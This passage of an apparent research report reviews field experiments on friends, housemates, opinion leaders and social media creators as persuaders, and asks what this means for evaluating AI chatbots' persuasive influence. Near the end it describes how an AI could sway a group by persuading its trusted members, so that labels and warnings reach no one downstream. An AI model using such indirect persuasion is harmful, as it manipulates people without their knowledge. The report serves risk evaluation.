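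In an evaluation, whether the persuader is labeled as an AI or a human can change the result by more than the relationship being measured. If long-standing users know they are talking to an AI, and strangers in the comparison group suspect they are talking to a human, a difference between the groups could come from the label alone. In ordinary use, people generally know that their assistant is an AI, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that makes it more or less persuasive.

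People's beliefs about a chatbot's aims may matter more than whether they think it is human. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that labeling the chatbot as an AI made almost no difference. Support for a policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, although 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce the chatbot's effect. This fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, as their warnings also gave people a reason to question the AI's motives. A person who has used an assistant for a year may have stopped questioning its motives, or may be so sure of them that a warning has little effect, but none of these experiments included such users.

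## Friends, family and neighbours as persuaders

Reminding a friend to vote for a congestion charge they already support is mobilisation, not persuasion, because it doesn't change their mind. Nearly all the randomised experiments on friends and relatives test mobilisation, partly because American public records show whether a person voted but not how they voted.

These experiments avoid the problem that friends resemble each other, because researchers decide at random who gets a friend's message. An ideal test would also send everyone the same message, with half receiving it from a friend and half from a stranger. None of the main experiments fully does this, so it matters what else differed besides the relationship.

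### Friends' faces on Facebook

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a banner with an appeal to vote, a link to polling places and an "I Voted" button. The banner also displayed photos of up to six of the user's friends who had already pressed the button (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 611,000 other users saw the banner without the photos, and 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records.

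Compared with no banner, the banner with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (95% margin of error about ±0.33), while the banner without faces had an estimated effect of 0.00 points (about ±0.55). The faces therefore seem to account for the whole effect, though the wide margins make this uncertain.

This comes close to the ideal test, because the request was identical in both versions. But the photos also showed people that their friends had voted, and no group saw the faces of strangers who had voted. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeing friends from the effect of seeing voters, although both versions included a count of Facebook users who said they had voted.

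The banner also seems to have affected close friends of those who saw it. For each close friend assigned to the version with faces, a person became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues identified close friends by how often two people interacted on the site. The average user had about ten, and these ties made up 7% of all friendships. The other 139 or so friends made no detectable difference. The researchers estimate that the banner produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The estimate for close friends is uncertain, because 0.224 is only just outside the range that chance alone would produce (−0.181 to 0.174).

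This result shows that influence passed mainly between people who were close. It is often read as showing that strong ties are more persuasive, but close friends also talk more, so they had more chances to mention the election. Facebook had no record of any offline conversations between them.

In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election with 15 million users matched to voting records. Turnout rose by 0.24 percentage points, and by another 0.10 points for each close friend assigned to see the banner. The study confirmed that the banner's effect spread to close friends, but it did not retest the added effect of showing friends' faces, because every banner could include friends who had voted.

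### What passes between people who live together

Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious*, tested whether an appeal to vote also affects the other voter in a household. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and gave whoever opened the door an appeal either to vote or to recycle. Nickerson then compared turnout under the two appeals among the people who had not come to the door. Households where someone answers differ from those where nobody does, and the recycling appeal let him compare only households where someone had answered.

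In both of his experiments, about 60% of the effect on the person who answered the door passed to their housemate. If the appeal made the first person 10 percentage points more likely to vote, the housemate became about 6 points more likely to vote, without having met the canvasser. The Facebook figures are similar. In 2010, a close friend's banner had 57% of the effect of a person's own banner (0.224 ÷ 0.39), and in 2012 it had 42%.

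Nickerson shows convincingly that voting spreads within households, but his design did not hold the message fixed, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that a housemate is less persuasive than a canvasser. The canvasser delivered a prepared appeal to everyone who answered, whereas the housemate may have passed on a summary of it, or said nothing about it and suggested walking to the polling station together. If the subject came up in only half of the households, and the canvassing had no effect on the housemate in the others, the effect where it did come up would be 12 points, which is larger than the canvasser's own.

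### Texts from friends

Outvote, a phone app, let people choose contacts to remind about the 2018 US midterm elections and then took them through the list one at a time. For research purposes, the app skipped each contact with a probability of 5%. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) compares the skipped contacts with the rest.

Many users gave up before the end of their list, and some went back and texted people the app had skipped. As a result, people the app hadn't skipped were only about 25 percentage points more likely to get a text than those it had. Not being skipped raised turnout by 2.09 points in the main analysis, which covered 27,464 people. Dividing 2.09 by 0.25 gives an effect of about 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3) on the people who got a text because they weren't skipped.

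Schein and colleagues contrast this with an average of 0.44 points for mass texts from organisations. Often over 90% of those texts are delivered, which implies an effect of about 0.49 points for each person who receives one. Texts from friends therefore appear to be 17 times as effective. But the app sent no texts from strangers, and the figure for mass texts comes from other studies, with different voters and elections. The app's users also chose whom to contact.

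An estimated 98% of the messages were a default text or a minor variation on one. The most common began with the sender saying they were reminding all their friends to vote, which an organisation could not credibly say to a stranger. People may also be more likely to open a text from a number they know. That would give friends an advantage, but it would come from more people reading the message rather than from the message being more persuasive once read.

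The 8.3 is probably also too high, because it is smaller than the roughly 10 points that the study could reliably detect.

A larger trial in Georgia found a much smaller effect. Vote Rev, an advocacy group that promotes this kind of campaigning, describes the trial in *High traffic on-the-spot relational turnout* (2023). Before the state's 2022 Senate runoff, canvassers stopped pedestrians and asked them to text five friends or relatives. When a pedestrian named a friend, an app told the canvasser whether that friend should get a text. Among 33,484 friends, turnout was 0.51 percentage points higher for those assigned to get one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so the true effect could be zero or the same as that of a mass text from an organisation.

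The texts in Georgia may have had less effect because they were less sincere. The Outvote users had installed an app to contact their friends, while the pedestrians were texting because a stranger with a tablet had just asked them to. Observers saw some pedestrians pretend to send the text or promise to send it later. Voters in a closely watched runoff had probably also received plenty of reminders already.

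### Campaigns run through acquaintances

*Turnout Nation* (Green and McClellan, 2020) reports the largest effect. Before local elections in 2019, 43 volunteer "captains" each listed about 20 friends, relatives or neighbours. The researchers randomly chose half of each list for the captain to mobilise. Turnout was 13.2 percentage points higher among the 387 people chosen than among the 386 who were not, with a standard error of 3.2. This intent-to-treat estimate includes chosen people whom the captains failed to contact.

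By comparison, Green and McClellan put the intent-to-treat effect of campaign texts at under half a point, of commercial phone calls at about one point or less, and of door-to-door canvassing at under three. But captains did much more than deliver a canvasser's message. They were told to contact people several times, preferably in person, help them plan when to vote, ask them to promise to vote, and request a selfie afterwards. A stranger who did all this might also get better results than an ordinary canvasser, if people tolerated it.

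The effect was largest in Ohio, at 17.1 points, compared with 9.5 elsewhere. The captains there mostly picked names from lists of registered voters living near them, so their contacts may have been neighbours more often than close friends. An organiser also checked on the captains constantly, sometimes emailing them for the fifth time in five days. If the difference is real, persistence may matter more than closeness, but a gap of this size could easily be chance.

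Most campaigns of this kind have had much smaller effects. *The impact of a relational contact* (Zucker, 2020) reviewed 15 trials for Vote Rev. Most raised turnout by between 0.3 and 4 percentage points among the people volunteers were supposed to contact. The effect was 22.6 points in the smallest trial, which had 42 such people, and −0.1 points in the largest, which had 11 million. In the largest, volunteers contacted only about 1% of the people on their lists.

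To find the effect of an actual contact, Zucker divided each result by the share of people contacted because of the trial. Most campaigns had not measured this share well, so he had to assume it. In one trial where turnout rose by 1.2 points, a contact raised turnout by 2 points if volunteers reached 60% of their targets, but by 6 points if they reached 20%. Zucker's preferred average is 2.8 points, and the estimates from his other models range from 1.2 to 5.0. The one trial he considers to have a reliably high contact rate, in Wisconsin in 2016, implies about 2 points, though its targets were very likely to vote anyway.

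People often agree to contact their friends and then don't. Before the 2022 midterms, canvassers collected promises from 30,838 people to remind up to five friends to vote, according to Vote Rev's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024). The researchers then tested whether sending these people a reminder of their promise increased turnout. The peer-reviewed account, *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024), reports negligible differences in turnout, both for the people who made the promises and for their friends. The trial randomised the reminders rather than the conversations, so it does not show that friends have no influence.

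### A letter from an organisation or through a relative

A 2024 trial in Texas came closer to holding the message fixed. Many people there who have been charged with or convicted of a felony are allowed to vote but don't know it. Grassroots Leadership's *Fighting Injustice at the Ballot Box* (2025) describes letters that all contained the same facts about eligibility, registration form and stamped envelope. Some people received a letter signed by the organisation's leaders, and others one signed by an organiser who had been in prison. For another group, the letter went to a relative, neighbour or housemate who was registered to vote, and asked them to help the person register.

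About 1.5% of people who were sent nothing registered or updated their registration. The leaders' letter increased this rate by 25.3% (about 0.4 percentage points), the former prisoner's letter by 17.9% (about 0.3 points), and the letter to an acquaintance by 6% (about 0.1 points). The letter from someone with a similar past did no better than the leaders' letter, and going through an acquaintance seems to have done worse than writing to the person directly.

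The indirect letter had disadvantages unrelated to how persuasive acquaintances are. The acquaintances had to read it and decide to act on it. When the researchers could not find a registered acquaintance for someone, they sent no letter, which lowers the average effect. When the letter went to a family member in the same household, registrations rose by 18.8%. If half of those relatives passed the message on, its effect where they did would have been about twice as large, but nobody knows how many did.

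Grassroots Leadership also ran a trial in the style of Turnout Nation, with 48 captains and 621 of their acquaintances. Registrations rose by 35% in relative terms, but this could be due to chance. Among people who had not been registered before, the increase was about six percentage points and statistically significant, though a subgroup result is weaker evidence than one for the whole sample. The captains said they would have liked time for several conversations with each person.

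The Texas trials are on the border between mobilisation and persuasion. Grassroots Leadership notes that many of the people contacted doubted that voting was worthwhile, so some of those who registered may have changed their minds. None of the letters were meant to change anyone's view of a policy or a candidate.

### Changing minds

Campaigns that can raise turnout often cannot change whom people vote for. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. Their best estimate is that letters, calls and doorstep visits have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election.

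Kalla and Broockman argue that voters in a general election already have a party to guide them and have heard most of the arguments by the time a canvasser calls. In line with this, campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels don't help. Campaigns also persuaded people many months before a general election, but the effect usually wore off before polling day. In rare cases, campaigns found voters who stayed persuadable. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that one organisation ran early experiments to find such voters, and in one state gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls and intuition.

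All this contact came from campaigns, so friends might still persuade people where campaigns failed. But results about turnout are a poor guide to persuasion, because a canvasser can make someone more likely to vote without making them more likely to choose the canvasser's candidate. The same may be true of a friend.

People can also change their minds without knowing the persuader. In the best-known example, canvassers in Miami used deep canvassing to talk to voters on their doorsteps about transgender people. According to *Contagion in social attitudes about prejudice* (Bond, 2018), the canvasser explained that the voter might have to decide on a law against discrimination, described a time they had been judged themselves, and asked the voter for a similar experience. The canvasser then asked how transgender people might feel when judged. A comparison group had a conversation about recycling.

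Broockman and Kalla, who ran the experiment, say that one conversation with a stranger changed the attitudes of about one in ten voters, and that the change lasted for three months. Many people feel strongly about the subject. Because everyone talked to a stranger, the experiment doesn't show whether a friend using the same method would do better. A friend might already know about the voter's experiences, or might find it awkward to ask about them.

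Even a stranger's written argument can persuade people. In a study in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), people read arguments against their own opinions, written by other members of the public. About 30% of the attempts succeeded and about 11% had the opposite effect, though the researchers could not distinguish the opposite effects from errors in measuring opinions. If these were all errors, and such errors are equally common in both directions, about 19% of the attempts really persuaded someone.

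It may matter little which stranger does the persuading. Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson, in *The Elements of Political Persuasion*, randomly assigned canvassers to districts and varied their arguments and the endorsements they cited. The campaign worked, but they found little evidence that some canvassers were more persuasive than others or that the choice of endorser mattered. This is only weak evidence against an effect of personal relationships, because friends may differ from strangers much more than strangers differ from each other.

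Bond's own study comes closest to an experiment on opinions passing between people who know each other. He analysed 191 people who had not met the Miami canvassers but lived with someone who had talked to them. Canvassers had encouraged voters who ended up supporting the law to discuss it with people they knew. Housemates of people who had the conversation about transgender people were generally more tolerant afterwards than housemates of people who talked about recycling. But Bond compared the groups on four indices at three points in time, and only one of the twelve differences was significant, a gap of 0.27 SD on an index of tolerance after three weeks. With that many comparisons, it would not be surprising for one to reach significance by chance. The results were somewhat stronger for housemates within 25 years of each other's age, who are more likely to be partners, siblings or friends.

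### How much a relationship adds

The ratios below compare the effect of a message that involves an acquaintance with the effect of one that doesn't. For texts and captains, the comparison figures come from other studies.

| Study | Relationship compared | Message held fixed? | Outcome | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and colleagues | Banner with friends' faces or without | Yes, apart from the faces | Voting | Undefined (0.39 ÷ 0.00) |
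| Nickerson | Housemate's influence or a canvasser's visit | No | Voting | 0.6 |
| Schein and colleagues | Friends' texts or organisations' texts | No | Voting | About 17 (2 to 31) |
| Vote Rev | Friends' texts or organisations' texts | No | Voting | About 1.2 |
| Green and McClellan | Captains or door-to-door canvassers | No | Voting | More than 4 |
| Grassroots Leadership | Letter through an acquaintance or sent directly | Nearly | Registering to vote | 0.24 |
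| Bond | Housemates of people canvassed on either topic | No | Opinion | No estimate |

A friend's message plausibly has between one and six times the effect of a mass text on turnout. The low end is close to the Georgia result, and the high end is Zucker's 2.8 percentage points divided by the 0.49 points for a mass text. This range implies a relational effect of between 0 and about 2.3 points, part of which is probably due to people reading friends' messages more often.

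The sixfold ratio is high mainly because mass texts have so little effect, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a conversation that is already persuasive. If a stranger's argument for the congestion charge moves people by 10 points out of 100, adding 2.3 points would make a friend about 1.2 times as persuasive. Multiplying the stranger's effect by six would move the average person from 40 to 100, the top of the scale.

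These studies provide no randomised estimate of the relational effect on opinions. Bond cites an estimate that spouses are about three times as influential as other people in someone's life, but it comes from observational research, where similarity can be mistaken for influence. A working range from no advantage to three times a stranger's effect is therefore largely a guess, and the relational effect could also be negative. An ordinary friend would match the AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues only near the top of that range.

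It is even less certain how far this applies to an AI. Green and McClellan suggest that acquaintances mobilise people well because they are easy to reach, are more credible than campaign workers, and will probably see the voter again, which makes a promise harder to break. An assistant that someone uses every day is easy to reach and may have become credible, but few people are likely to be embarrassed to tell it they didn't vote. If this accountability explains most of a friend's advantage, an assistant would gain much less from a long relationship than a friend does. It might make up for this by raising the subject more often than a friend would dare to. Because the first possibility would reduce an assistant's gain relative to a friend's and the second would increase it, evaluators cannot correct a one-shot result for AI by multiplying it by a ratio measured among friends.

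## Opinion leaders and influence that spreads through groups

Many streets have someone the neighbours ask about schools, builders and local politics. If that person comes to support a congestion charge, several neighbours may follow, including some who never heard the argument that persuaded her. An evaluation that tests participants separately would count her change of mind but miss theirs.

How much this omission matters depends on whether opinion leaders like her sway more people than others do, and on how far a view spreads after they pass it on.

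### The two-step flow

The idea of opinion leaders comes from a study of the 1940 US presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to know how voters in Erie County, Ohio, made up their minds, so their team interviewed a panel of about 600 people every month from May to November. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that people talked about the election more than they followed it in the media, and that these conversations seemed more likely to sway them.

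The researchers identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice on politics. The leaders followed the campaign in newspapers and on the radio more closely than other people. The researchers inferred a "two-step flow" from this, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else.

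Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. The interviewers asked who had influenced the women's recent choices about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then checked the answers with some of the people named. This was better than letting leaders identify themselves. But both studies relied on people's memories of conversations, and because neither varied who talked to whom, they could not separate influence from homophily.

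Katz and Lazarsfeld defined opinion leaders as people likely to influence others "in their immediate environment", such as neighbours and colleagues. Marketers and campaigners later made the much larger claim that a small group of influential people determines what a whole country thinks or buys.

### Do a few influential people drive change?

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the larger claim with computer simulations of 10,000 people, each of whom could influence a few others chosen at random. One person started with a new idea, and the others adopted it once a large enough share of the people who influenced them had done so. Watts and Dodds compared how many people eventually adopted the idea when it started with an average person and when it started with an "influential", meaning someone in the top 10% for the number of people they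 influenced.

Suppose people adopt an idea when at least 18% of those they listen to have adopted it. Someone who listens to five people will adopt it as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. Someone who listens to ten needs two. If everyone has very few contacts, the idea has too few routes to spread, and if everyone has many, a single adopter convinces nobody. Between these extremes, the idea can spread to most of the population from almost any starting point.

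When people influenced three others on average, the influentials influenced about six, but the chains they started were barely larger than anyone else's. The size of a chain depended mostly on whether enough easily influenced people were connected to each other. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dry wood rather than on the spark.

These influentials were arguably not very influential, so Watts and Dodds ran further simulations in which the most influential person influenced 119 others, about 40 times the average. Where large chains were only just possible, the influentials started chains more than ten times as large as average. But large chains were generally less successful than in the more equal networks, because the easily influenced people had fewer others to pass the idea on to. Arranging people into groups tended to make the influentials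 less important. In some tightly knit networks they started smaller chains than average, because they mostly dealt with other influentials, who were hard to influence.

The results also held when Watts and Dodds replaced the threshold with an infection-like rule, under which each contact has a separate chance of passing on the idea. Influentials still had only a modest advantage in starting large chains.

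These simulations show that the larger claim does not follow from the existence of opinion leaders, but they do not show that it is false, and Watts and Dodds say their models are not realistic. The models also leave out the relational effect. A leader in the model can influence more people than others do, but each of those people gives the leader's opinion no more weight than anyone else's. If the neighbours gave the local expert's view three times the usual weight, she could matter more than the simulations suggest.

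### Trials that recruited opinion leaders

Medical researchers have extensively tested the use of opinion leaders. Publishing research in journals had often failed to change what clinicians did. *Is the involvement of opinion leaders in the implementation of research findings a feasible strategy?* describes how health services looked instead to the norms of clinicians' peer groups.

*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 24 randomised trials in which opinion leaders encouraged their colleagues to follow evidence-based guidelines. In most trials, researchers identified the leaders by asking staff which colleagues were knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching. In the 18 trials with usable data, compliance rose by a median of 10.8 percentage points more than in the comparison groups, and the middle half of the results ran from 3.5 to 14.6 points. The effect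 on patients' health was uncertain.

Many of these programmes combined leaders with other measures. When both groups received the same other measures and only one had leaders, the median gain was 7.1 points, with the middle half of the results between −1.4 and 19. This is closer to the leaders' own contribution, but it doesn't isolate the relational effect. To measure that, a trial would need a comparison group that received the same teaching from an ordinary colleague.

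In an earlier Cochrane review of 18 trials, the effect of opinion leaders ranged from a 15% decrease in compliance to a 72% increase, according to *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare*. We can't tell from the trials why the results varied so much, because most of them barely described what the leaders did. *‘It depends’*, an overview of 86 reviews, questions how useful the Cochrane review is for this reason.

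HIV prevention gives a clearer example of a result that did not carry over. In *HIV Risk Behavior Reduction Following Intervention with Key Opinion Leaders of Population* (1991), Kelly and colleagues described a programme in the gay bars of a small US city. Bartenders chose popular customers, whom the researchers trained to recommend safer sex to their friends. The share of men who reported unprotected anal sex in the previous two months fell from 36.9% to 27.5%, while little changed in the comparison cities.

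The US National Institute of Mental Health later funded a much larger trial of the same approach in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe. The results, reported in 2010, showed that communities with trained leaders did no better than those without. Risky behaviour fell in both groups. Everyone in the study was offered testing and counselling, which may have caused the fall and left the leaders little to add. The first study had trained leaders in only one city, so something else that happened there could have contributed to its result.

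A trial in 56 New Jersey middle schools was better suited to testing whether a person's social position matters. In *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow asked students whom they spent time with. In each of half the schools, they then invited a randomly chosen group of students to campaign against bullying and other conflict. Over a year, those schools recorded about 30% fewer disciplinary reports of student conflict than the others. Because the groups were chosen at random, some happened to include more of the best-connected students, and the effect was larger in those schools. Well-connected students may also be more confident or better liked, so this does not prove that their connections caused the larger effect.

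Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of Social Contagion for Diverse Outcomes in Structured Experiments in Isolated Villages*, tested a way to find well-connected people without mapping the whole network. They offered 22 months of health education to some households in 176 Honduran villages. In some villages they chose the households at random, and in others they asked randomly chosen people to name a friend and taught the friend's household. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so this method tends to find them. With it, the researchers needed to teach fewer households to reach a given level of uptake across a village. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and things that were easy to adopt spread further.

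That last finding may help explain why the trials disagree. Watts and Dodds's simulations also suggest that leaders can achieve little if the people around them aren't ready to change. The method of choosing leaders may matter too, because Flodgren and colleagues note that different methods identify different people, and that someone who leads opinion on one clinical question may not lead it on another. Leaders may also lose influence when researchers give them a formal role, since colleagues then hear their opinion in a workshop instead of asking for it.

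### Creators whose followers feel they know them

Katz and Lazarsfeld's definition leaves out columnists and media personalities, whose audiences don't know them personally. Social media creators are harder to classify. They speak to thousands or millions of people, but they also answer comments and talk about their own lives, and many followers develop a parasocial relationship with them.

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, studied the influence of social media creators during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five creators they did not already follow, from August to December. Depending on the group, the creators posted mostly about politics from a progressive viewpoint, mostly about subjects such as food or fashion with an occasional progressive video on a policy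 issue, or almost never about politics. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the creators' non-political content. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

Around the election, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 SD more liberal than people who followed the non-political ones, partly because the non-political group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this shift happened because that group spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well. But in January, when choosing where to donate, the followers of progressive creators also favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than both the non-political group and people who had received no encouragement. The creators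 had no detectable effect on voter turnout or protest.

Mostly apolitical progressive creators and political ones had similar effects on policy views, although only 20% of the apolitical creators' videos touched on politics, compared with 77% of the political creators'. Each political video from an apolitical creator therefore seems to have had several times the effect of one from a political creator. Chmel and colleagues attribute this to trust. Participants rated the apolitical creators as more trustworthy and informative, and the effects were largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed.

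This is some of the best evidence that a parasocial relationship helps to persuade, but there are other explanations. The first few political videos may have most of the effect, in which case creators who post many more would always look less effective per video. The content also differed, since the apolitical creators made fact-checked, non-partisan videos for a programme called the Better Internet Initiative, while the political ones often attacked the Republican Party. People also rated the creators after months of watching them, so being persuaded may have raised their trust. When the researchers instead used ratings predicted from what they knew about people beforehand, they found a similar but less precise pattern.

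Another group received similar progressive messages by text and email, and these generally had smaller effects than the creators did. The two groups heard from different messengers about roughly the same issues, but people also had a financial reason to pay attention to the creators and none to read the emails.

Chmel and colleagues expect creators to have more influence over people who chose to follow them and have done so for years. That is plausible, but they also cite a study in which long-standing fans of Instagram influencers disengaged when the influencers suddenly began posting about politics after the start of the war between Israel and Hamas. A close relationship could make each message more persuasive but reduce the number of messages people are willing to hear.

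### How far a change of mind spreads

Suppose that 5% of a town of 100,000 people discuss the congestion charge with a chatbot, and that the chatbot brings 10% of them round to supporting it. That is 500 people. Each of them talks about such things with ten others and has a 3% chance of persuading each one, so on average every convert produces 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 further converts. The 500 persuade 150 people, who persuade another 45, and so on. As long as each convert produces fewer than one more on average, the total settles at:

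*total persuaded = persuaded directly ÷ (1 − contacts × chance of persuading each)*

Here that is 500 ÷ 0.7, or about 714 people, so spillover adds 43% to the direct effect.

The next table adds two variations. In the first, the 500 people the chatbot persuades are opinion leaders with 20 contacts each, but the people they persuade have the usual ten. In the second, everyone has ten contacts, but the chatbot is a familiar assistant that persuades 13% of the people who talk to it.

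| Scenario | Persuaded directly | By those people | In later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, unfamiliar chatbot | 500 | 150 | 64 | 714 |
| Opinion leaders, unfamiliar chatbot | 500 | 300 | 129 | 929 |
| Ordinary people, familiar assistant | 650 | 195 | 84 | 929 |

With these numbers, reaching people who have twice as many contacts is equivalent to a relational effect of 3 percentage points, and a one-shot evaluation would not measure either.

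The 3% is an assumption, and none of these studies measured how often people pass on a view they got from an AI. The calculation also overestimates the spread in some ways. Friends tend to have friends in common, so the later steps will keep reaching the same people. Some converts will lose interest before mentioning the subject to anyone, and friends will talk others out of it.

Very large spillover estimates are also suspect because they lead to implausible totals if the effect keeps spreading from friend to friend. Bond and colleagues' estimates for Facebook's voting banner imply about 4.7 extra votes through close friends for each of the 60,000 direct ones. If each of those votes had led to another 4.7, and so on, the fifth step alone would have added more than 130 million votes, over twice the number of users in the experiment. Either the estimate is too high or the friends responded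 to something that did not recur at each step, such as seeing a post about the election.

### Could an AI be an opinion leader?

Flodgren and colleagues describe opinion leadership as an informal role that people earn by being technically competent, being easy to approach and following their group's norms. An AI assistant can be competent and is always available, but it has no standing in the group to gain or lose. An assistant that an employer adds to the office chat resembles what the health literature calls a "champion", someone management appoints to promote a change. Flodgren and colleagues warn against confusing champions with opinion leaders, because it is unclear whether champions have any influence beyond their official position.

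An assistant that millions consult is more like a creator than a neighbour. It might resemble the apolitical creators, since it seldom brings up politics and most people use it for other things. If trust explains why those creators' occasional political videos worked so well, an assistant that has spent a year helping someone with recipes and letters could have a similar advantage. But creators' followers can see that many others watch and approve, whereas conversations with an assistant are usually private.

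Private conversations can still affect a group if enough people have them. Suppose someone listens to ten people and will support the charge once two of them do, as in Watts and Dodds's threshold model. If 5% of the town talk to the chatbot and it persuades a tenth of those, the chance that it has persuaded at least two of the ten is about 0.1%. If everyone talks to it, the chance rises to about 26%. A 20-fold increase in reach therefore raises the chance more than 200-fold. The two people would also seem to have reached their view independently, even though the same chatbot persuaded them both.

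### An AI among the people being persuaded

An AI can also join a group conversation as a member. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested a version of this with 480 people in Japan. One AI agent urged each participant to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. In most of the conversations, a second agent, Yuu, was also a target of the persuasion. Yuu first raised doubts. In some versions it was persuaded in the third of five rounds, and in others it stayed unconvinced. Some participants had a short friendly chat with Yuu beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

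The researchers used five-point scales to compare people's eating habits before the conversation with how they wanted to eat afterwards. The table shows how much more or less people changed than those who talked to the persuader alone.

| Yuu's behaviour | Friendly chat first? | Difference from persuader alone (points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won over | Yes | +0.27 | No |
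| Won over | No | −0.16 | No |
| Stayed unconvinced | Yes | −0.36 | Yes |

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. People changed more when Yuu gave in after a friendly chat than when it held out, but adding an agent that gave in was not detectably better than having no second agent. The evidence is clearer that an AI sceptic made the persuader less effective.

The friendly chat bears most directly on relationships. When Yuu was persuaded, people who had chatted with it first changed by 0.43 points more than those who hadn't, a statistically significant difference. A few minutes of acquaintance may have made Yuu's example more persuasive. However, the chat also got people talking about their own unhealthy habits, which could have made them keener to change regardless of what they thought of Yuu. Before the experiment began, every participant had also practised judging whether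 an AI agent had been persuaded, so many could have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Earlier experiments that Sasaki and Inaba review also had mixed results. Some found that people conform to a group of robots, others did not, and one found that children conformed while adults tended to resist. In one study, adding more AI persuaders made people feel left out and harder to persuade, but in a more recent one, several agents together created social pressure that changed opinions. Part of the difficulty is that five agents running on the same model do not provide five independent opinions. People who realise this have little reason to give the agents' agreement extra weight, but they may still feel outnumbered.

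### Persuading the leader instead

An AI can influence a group it has no position in if it can persuade someone who does. In the trials in hospitals, schools and villages, researchers supplied a message that trusted local people passed on. An AI could take the researchers' place, and the neighbours would then hear about the congestion charge from the woman they always ask. The relational effect would come from their trust in her, so they wouldn't need to trust the AI or to have ever used it.

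None of these trials used an AI to persuade the leaders, and leaders may be harder to persuade than other people. They tend to be better informed, and in Watts and Dodds's threshold model they need to hear an idea from more people before they accept it. In the town of 100,000, where the chatbot persuades 10% of ordinary people, targeting leaders with 20 contacts is worthwhile only if it persuades at least about 7.7% of them. A one-shot evaluation could estimate the percentage of leaders persuaded by recruiting people whom others in their group had named as sources of advice.

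The usual safeguards would work less well when influence spreads through a group. A label or a warning that a chatbot is trying to persuade people reaches only the person who talks to it. If she passes its views on to her neighbours, they would have no reason to think an AI was involved.

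## How often persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

The calculations for the town of 100,000 assumed that 5% of people would discuss the congestion charge with a chatbot. If only 0.5% did, every total would be a tenth as large, however much people trusted the chatbot. One-shot evaluations can't measure this percentage.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In John Zaller's account of how opinions change, a person must first receive a message, meaning notice and understand it, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive most messages, but they already have opinions and know the counterarguments. People who ignore politics might be easier to sway, but they seldom hear the message.

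Suppose a campaign for a congestion charge reaches 80% of a town's most attentive residents and persuades 5% of those it reaches, so 4% of the group change their minds. It reaches 50% of moderately attentive residents and persuades 20% of those, or 10% of the group. It reaches 10% of the least attentive residents and persuades 30% of those, or 3% of the group. In an experiment that paid everyone to listen, the least attentive residents would be the easiest to persuade, but the real campaign persuades the smallest share of them.

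In 1959, Carl Hovland, who had run the Oppenheimer experiment with Weiss, tried to explain why experiments often changed many people's opinions when surveys of real campaigns found that few people were affected. In an experiment, everyone receives the message, including people who would normally have avoided it. Experimenters also tend to choose topics that people care less about, and to measure opinions soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, people discuss what they have heard with friends and family, who may reinforce the message or undo its effect.

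### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one person, accounting for both of Zaller's steps. They divided the estimated cost of getting someone to watch a campaign advertisement or talk to a chatbot by the chance that this would change the person's mind.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
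|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants paid through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than a human advocate's video only because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the effects. Several weeks after exposure, each had raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest figure for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

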